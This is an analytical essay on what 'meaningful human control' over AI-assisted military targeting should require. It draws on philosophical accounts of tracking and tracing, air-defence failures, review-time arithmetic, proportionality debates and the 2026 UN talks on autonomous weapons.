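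Article 36 wanted meaningful human control over *individual attacks*. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, observed that people were using the phrase "meaningful human control" without those last words, so it could also mean control over weapon systems or their critical functions. The difference matters a lot for an advisory system, because an army could control Maven very well as a system by testing it, limiting who may use it and keeping the power to switch it off, even if nobody looks closely at the entry for one school.

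The vagueness of "meaningful human control" also helped the phrase spread. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) write that its "constructive ambiguity" made dialogue easier, and that the phrase let governments avoid the hard problem of where automation ends and autonomy begins.

### The wording that states prefer

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American diplomats told the Geneva talks in 2018 that no single level suits every situation, and that judgement differs from manual control. For example, a ship's captain who expects a missile attack may switch on a gun that fires by itself. The captain has exercised judgement about using force, although nobody controls the individual shots.

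Britain's 2022 policy on military AI calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. People can be involved by supervising a weapon as it operates or by setting limits on it beforehand. A weapon that hunts submarines in the open ocean may need less supervision than one used in a city.

| Wording | Main reason for it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
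| Meaningful human control over individual attacks (Article 36) | Somebody should have considered each attack. | How much information and time are enough |
| Appropriate levels of human judgment (United States) | The right level depends on the weapon and the situation. | Who decides what is appropriate, and whether one early decision will do |
| Context-appropriate human involvement (Britain) | People can shape an outcome through design and limits as well as supervision. | Whether the person involved could have changed the outcome |

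The chair of the UN's expert group on autonomous weapons has since combined these terms in a background paper on "context-appropriate human judgement and control", listed in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*.

Villar, in *Beyond Anthropic’s Red Line*, thinks the choice between "control" and "judgement" matters. Diplomats have come to understand control mostly as the ability to intervene in time. Judgement means assessing whether a particular target is lawful in the circumstances. An officer with a working veto button but no evidence about the target has control in that sense, but she has nothing on which to base a judgement. By this test, "judgement", the American term, sets a higher standard for a target reviewer than "control", the term Article 36 uses. But the American qualifier "appropriate" weakens that standard somewhat, because the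 army that wants the strike also decides how much judgement is appropriate.

### Tracking the world and people's reasons

Meaningful human control remains a vague and contested idea in law, as *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (2025) observes. The most developed attempt to make it precise is Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They begin with a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who ask what it takes for people to control their own actions.

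On that theory, a person is responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is the person's own. An agoraphobic may see a good reason to go outside and help a stranger but be unable to act on it. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons, but those reasons are the manipulator's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a weapon or a program as part of the process through which people act, and turn the two conditions into requirements for the whole arrangement of people and machines, which they call tracking and tracing.

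Tracking requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The term comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose rain stops play in a Wimbledon final between Federer and Nadal, and the broadcaster shows last year's final between the same players. A tennis fan who missed the interruption sees Federer win match point and switches off, believing he has won this year's final. Play then resumes and Federer does win. Her belief is true and she had good grounds for it, but she didn't *know* that he had won, because she would have believed the same thing if he had lost.

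Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply this to a method for finding out whether children are present at a target. The method tracks the facts if:

1. when there are no children, it would not report any; and
2. when there are children, it would report them.

The Pentagon's record of the Minab site met the first condition but failed the second, because it would have listed a naval facility whether or not the building had become a school. Strictly speaking, the record wasn't tracking anything even in the years when it was correct, since it was right only because the building had not yet changed.

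The other half of tracking concerns people's reasons. American commanders had an overwhelming reason not to bomb a primary school, and the no-strike list existed to help them act on such reasons. If the record had listed the building as a school, it would presumably have come off the target list. So the system may have responded properly to reasons, but it failed to respond to the facts. This suggests that better rules for ranking targets would not have protected the children in Minab.

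A system that deals in probabilities can still meet the tracking condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that people may have to set a reasonable threshold for how reliably the system responds to the facts, but they don't say what that threshold should be. If one in ten of Lavender's identifications was wrong, it might be reliable enough to suggest whom to investigate but far too unreliable to suggest bombing targets.

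They also accept that if a commander knowingly uses a crude weapon for an unlawful attack, and the weapon does what she wants, it is under meaningful human control. This seems right, even if it sounds perverse. She is fully responsible because she was in control, and whether she used that control well is a separate question. The same may be true of part of the Minab case. If commanders approved old entries for the sake of speed, as CNN's sources said, the targeting system served the reasons they acted on, even though those reasons were bad.

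### Tracing an outcome to a person

Tracing requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system be in a position to understand what it can do and what its effects may be. The same person must also be in a position to understand that other people may fairly blame them for those effects.

That person need not be in control at the last moment. A drunk driver may be unable to steer, but he is still responsible because he decided to drink. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also discuss airline pilots, who normally defer to an automatic collision-avoidance system in a split-second emergency. A pilot therefore has a duty to check beforehand, or have others check, that the system will let him do what he ought to do. Designers have a duty to make that check reasonably easy. Similarly, an analyst would have to find out before a shift starts whether the software checks the age of its records.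 A supplier could make that easy by showing on every entry the date a person last verified it.

The account also describes how tracing can fail when nobody has bad intentions. The programmers know a system's limits but don't feel responsible for its use, because they assume that commanders will make the important decisions. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the system. Tracing fails because no individual has both the understanding and the sense of responsibility that it requires.

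This was written eight years before the Minab strike, and it closely fits the reported confusion over whether Maven flagged stale records. Tracing might still have succeeded if, for example, one officer who managed the contract knew the check was missing and understood that people would hold her accountable for it. Pentagon investigators could ask whether there was such an officer.

For targeting, though, the tracing condition seems too easy to satisfy. Suppose the officer who set Lavender's threshold knew the system's error rate and expected to answer for the results. Lavender would meet the condition even if every reviewer spent 20 seconds on each name. It would fail Article 36's test, because nobody had adequate information about the individual attacks. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call their two conditions necessary and do not claim they are sufficient. But they deny that a person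 must always decide on each attack shortly before it happens. That is reasonable for a torpedo in an empty sea, but it is hard to see what could replace a proper look at each case when the targets are named people in a city.

Tracing tends to rely on who caused an outcome and who knew what. Kuilman (2025), in *AI that Glitters is not Gold*, argues that it also needs norms about who *ought* to answer. For example, a designer whose software puts one building at the top of a list encourages the officer to approve it but doesn't force her to. Facts about causes and knowledge won't settle whether the designer should share the blame. An army could decide much of this in advance by writing into its contracts and orders who must answer for which kind of failure.

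### Control that has become an empty formality

Air defence offers decades of evidence on what happens to human control in practice. At least 89 armed forces use systems that can detect, track and intercept aircraft or missiles. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) catalogued 28 of these systems and examined four that had been involved in disasters. The cases include three airliners shot down over the Persian Gulf (1988), Ukraine (2014) and Iran (2020), and Patriot batteries that fired on friendly aircraft.

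Bode and Watts found that as machines took over more tasks, operators moved from active control to passive supervision. The job that remains is "minimal but impossibly complex". An operator may have almost nothing to do until the system classifies something wrongly, and then has seconds to notice the error, work out its cause and stop the launch. They conclude that operators are unintentionally set up to fail, and that better training would help only up to a point.

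Bode and Watts worry more about precedent. Armies kept operating the systems although no government had announced that the operator's reduced role was good enough, and that role came to look normal while diplomats were still discussing what meaningful control should be. Bode and Watts want a treaty to require operators to understand how the system selects targets and where it is weak, to know enough about the situation, and to be able to question the machine's choice as well as abort the attack.

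These conditions apply easily to advisory software, but the time pressure doesn't. Unlike a crew facing an incoming missile, an analyst looking at a building that has stood for years can usually ask for another hour, unless a superior has decided otherwise. Where approval of fixed targets has become a formality, somebody has probably chosen a pace too fast for proper review.

In *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, Schwarz uses Fischer and Ravizza's theory, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do, but is much more pessimistic than they are. She also criticises systems that keep a person in the loop, such as ATLAS, a US Army project for armoured vehicles. ATLAS was meant to help crews find, identify and engage targets three times faster than they could by hand, by giving the operator a list of "objects of interest" to choose from.

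Schwarz argues that three things limit what such an operator can do. People working with fast computers tend to fall back on quick, automatic reasoning, so they suppress doubts and overlook missing evidence. They also cannot follow how a learned system reached its result. And armies buy these systems for their speed, which leaves little time to deliberate. In her view, the system shapes what the operator notices and which options seem reasonable, so the operator does not stand outside it and use it like a rifle. If so, the decision may no longer be fully the operator's own, and Fischer and Ravizza make that ownership a condition of responsibility.

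Schwarz makes a good case that an approval can be worthless, and experiments on automation bias support part of the argument. But the experiments also show that people don't always defer to the machine. The West Point cadets followed wrong advice in only about 8% of cases when they had something to check it against. Schwarz's argument doesn't show that every approval is worthless. Whether one is depends on things an army can supply, such as evidence and time.

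### Fourteen minutes for each target

The time an army allows for reviewing each target depends on the number of targets, the number of reviewers and the deadline. Suppose a hypothetical headquarters wants to approve 1,000 targets in 12 hours and has 20 reviewers. Together they have 20 × 12 × 60 = 14,400 minutes, or 14.4 minutes for each target, if nobody takes a break or stops to argue.

| Targets | Reviewers who look at each target | Minutes per review |
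|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 14.4 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 7.2 |
| 3,000 | 1 | 4.8 |
| 3,000 | 2 | 2.4 |

In fourteen minutes, a reviewer may be able to compare a recent photograph of a building with the record, but probably can't find out who sleeps there. If new software triples the number of proposed targets, the headquarters needs 60 reviewers to keep the same 14.4 minutes per target, though armies tend to buy such software hoping to need fewer people.

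An average can be misleading because some targets are easier to review than others. If 900 of the 1,000 took five minutes each, the reviewers would have 99 minutes for each of the other 100. A sensible team would divide its time this way, but it would need to know which targets were doubtful. The Minab entry described a fixed naval facility beside a real base, so reviewers would probably have treated it as easy.

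The army could instead set the review time first. If every target needs 30 minutes, the same 20 people can approve 480 in 12 hours, and the rest have to wait. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) takes a similar position, saying that control must cover speed and scale, and that systems must stay within the "cognitive capacities" of their users. It adds that an army cannot use time pressure it created to excuse skipped precautions. A minimum review time would be crude, because a reviewer can stare at a screen for half an hour and learn nothing, but it would be easy to write into an order and to audit.

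### Numbers and proportionality

The law requires a target to be military, and it also forbids an attack if the civilian harm planners expect would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Lawyers call this second rule proportionality, and no formula exists for it. The group Article 36 pointed out in 2013 that nobody can explain exactly when harm becomes excessive, so somebody has to make a moral judgement. The group also argued that the laws of war get their force from people who could break them and repeatedly choose not to, which a machine cannot do for them.

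Critics such as the legal scholar Jessica Dorsey fear that software will erode human judgement by reducing it to a comparison of numbers. Human Rights Watch, which cites her work, warns against replacing qualitative judgement with statistical inference.

Suppose a screen shows that a strike would kill an estimated four civilians and gives the target a military value of 71 out of 100. The law has no formula for weighing one number against the other. If the screen also turns green whenever the estimate is below five, a tired commander may take green to mean lawful, even though whoever set that limit as policy knew nothing about this target. The estimate may also count only deaths and leave out damage to the pumping station next door, which supplies a district with water.

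The objection is strong against the green light but much weaker against the estimate. A commander who learns that three families live above a weapons store can judge proportionality better than one who has to guess. Armies also estimated civilian deaths long before machine learning. Armies can keep the estimate, drop the colour, and make the commander write down why the expected harm was acceptable.

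### When a human makes things worse

Some critics think strict human control leads to more deaths. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* argues that keeping a person in the loop sometimes works less well than leaving them out, as with ships' self-defence systems, which have to respond faster than a human can. It adds that human control can be an illusion that distracts from other ways of making military AI safer.

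Human review can make outcomes worse. If a system classifies 95% of targets correctly and a reviewer who overrules it at will is right only 80% of the time, her involvement raises the number of errors among 1,000 targets from 50 to 200. Delay can also kill civilians, as when review holds up a strike on a launcher that is about to fire rockets at a town.

The argument is convincing for missile defence, where the target is usually a fast object heading for the ship and very few civilians look like one. Even there, the airliner shot down in 1988 is a warning, although the crew reportedly made that mistake, not the machine. For a building that can't move, an hour's delay generally does little harm, while a mistake can kill a hundred children. The comparison is also valid only if somebody has measured the 95% in conditions like those of the actual war. And a reviewer can be told to reject a target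 only when she finds evidence against it. That rule keeps most of the machine's accuracy and still lets her reject a target when she sees a playground in a photograph.

### Anthropic's red line

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons. Villar grants that such a limit may be ethically valuable, but objects that it seems to make the person who authorises an attack the main safeguard.

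The refusal to support fully autonomous weapons did not cover many military uses. It did not rule out Claude's use in Maven, because software that recommends targets for an officer to approve is not a fully autonomous weapon.

Villar goes further, arguing that decision support gives armies an "illusory" legitimacy. The public dislikes killer robots, so people are reassured to hear that a human approves every strike, even if that human cannot judge whether the target is lawful. She separates software that displays information for people to assess from software that produces finished target profiles for someone to approve. In her view, only the first kind leaves room for real judgement, because target profiles leave out the context that gives the data meaning.

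This claim does not hold for all such software. An analyst who receives a finished profile can still open the original imagery if the system links to it and she has time. But the distinction would make a good design rule: a profile should not be available for approval if its evidence is hidden.

There are also reasons to draw the line at autonomous weapons, as Anthropic did. Without a person between the model and the weapon, any model error that gets past the other safeguards could become an attack. Critics who say that a human in the loop isn't enough have not shown that having one is worthless. A company can also write a ban on autonomous weapons into a contract in fairly clear terms, but it would struggle to find out from outside a classified network whether reviewers take 20 seconds or 20 minutes.

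### What Geneva decided and what it left out

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that covers mines and blinding lasers. A group of government experts spent its last three years working on its chair's 2024 draft list of elements for an agreement, and adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript.

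Before the treaty's review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November, Human Rights Watch (2026), Amnesty International and the coalition Stop Killer Robots asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol. The conference instead gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding.

Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that most countries wanted binding rules, while the United States and Russia opposed them. Some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop". Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down". According to Anews, the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called it a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed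 opportunity and noted that 163 states had backed negotiations in a UN vote the month before.

Even a binding treaty might not cover software like Maven. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the experts' draft of December 2025, describes a lethal autonomous weapon as weapons and other technology joined into one system that can find, choose and attack a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A program that only recommends targets does not carry out the attack, and a person intervenes beforehand. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), published after the conference, describes the weapons at issue similarly.

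The definition probably covers a Patriot battery even in manual mode, because the word "can" includes a system that is able to fire without its crew. But it sets no standard for how well a person must intervene. A system stays outside the definition whether its reviewer approves every name in 20 seconds or investigates each one for a day. States that want to avoid the future rules would therefore have a reason to keep a person in the loop, but not to make that person's role useful.

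A newer set of UN discussions covers military AI in general, including advisory systems. For the June 2026 exchanges in Geneva, Human Rights Watch called for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system "as the basis for targeting decisions". The moratorium would last until states had ensured, among other things, that people exercise meaningful control over these systems, that the underlying data are reliable, and that life-and-death decisions are not automated in practice with human approval only on paper. The group also wants governments to disclose immediately how their forces use AI in attacks.

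Much depends on how the word "basis" is read. On a strict reading, an army could not attack a building that Maven had proposed, even after an analyst had confirmed from fresh photographs that it was a missile store. On a looser reading it could, because the photographs, not the software, would be the basis for the attack. The looser reading is easier to defend, since it forbids what went wrong in the worst accounts of Lavender and leaves armies free to use software that finds mistakes. For example, the Pentagon could continue its project to compare targets with public maps, because a program that only flags buildings that look like schools needs no moratorium.
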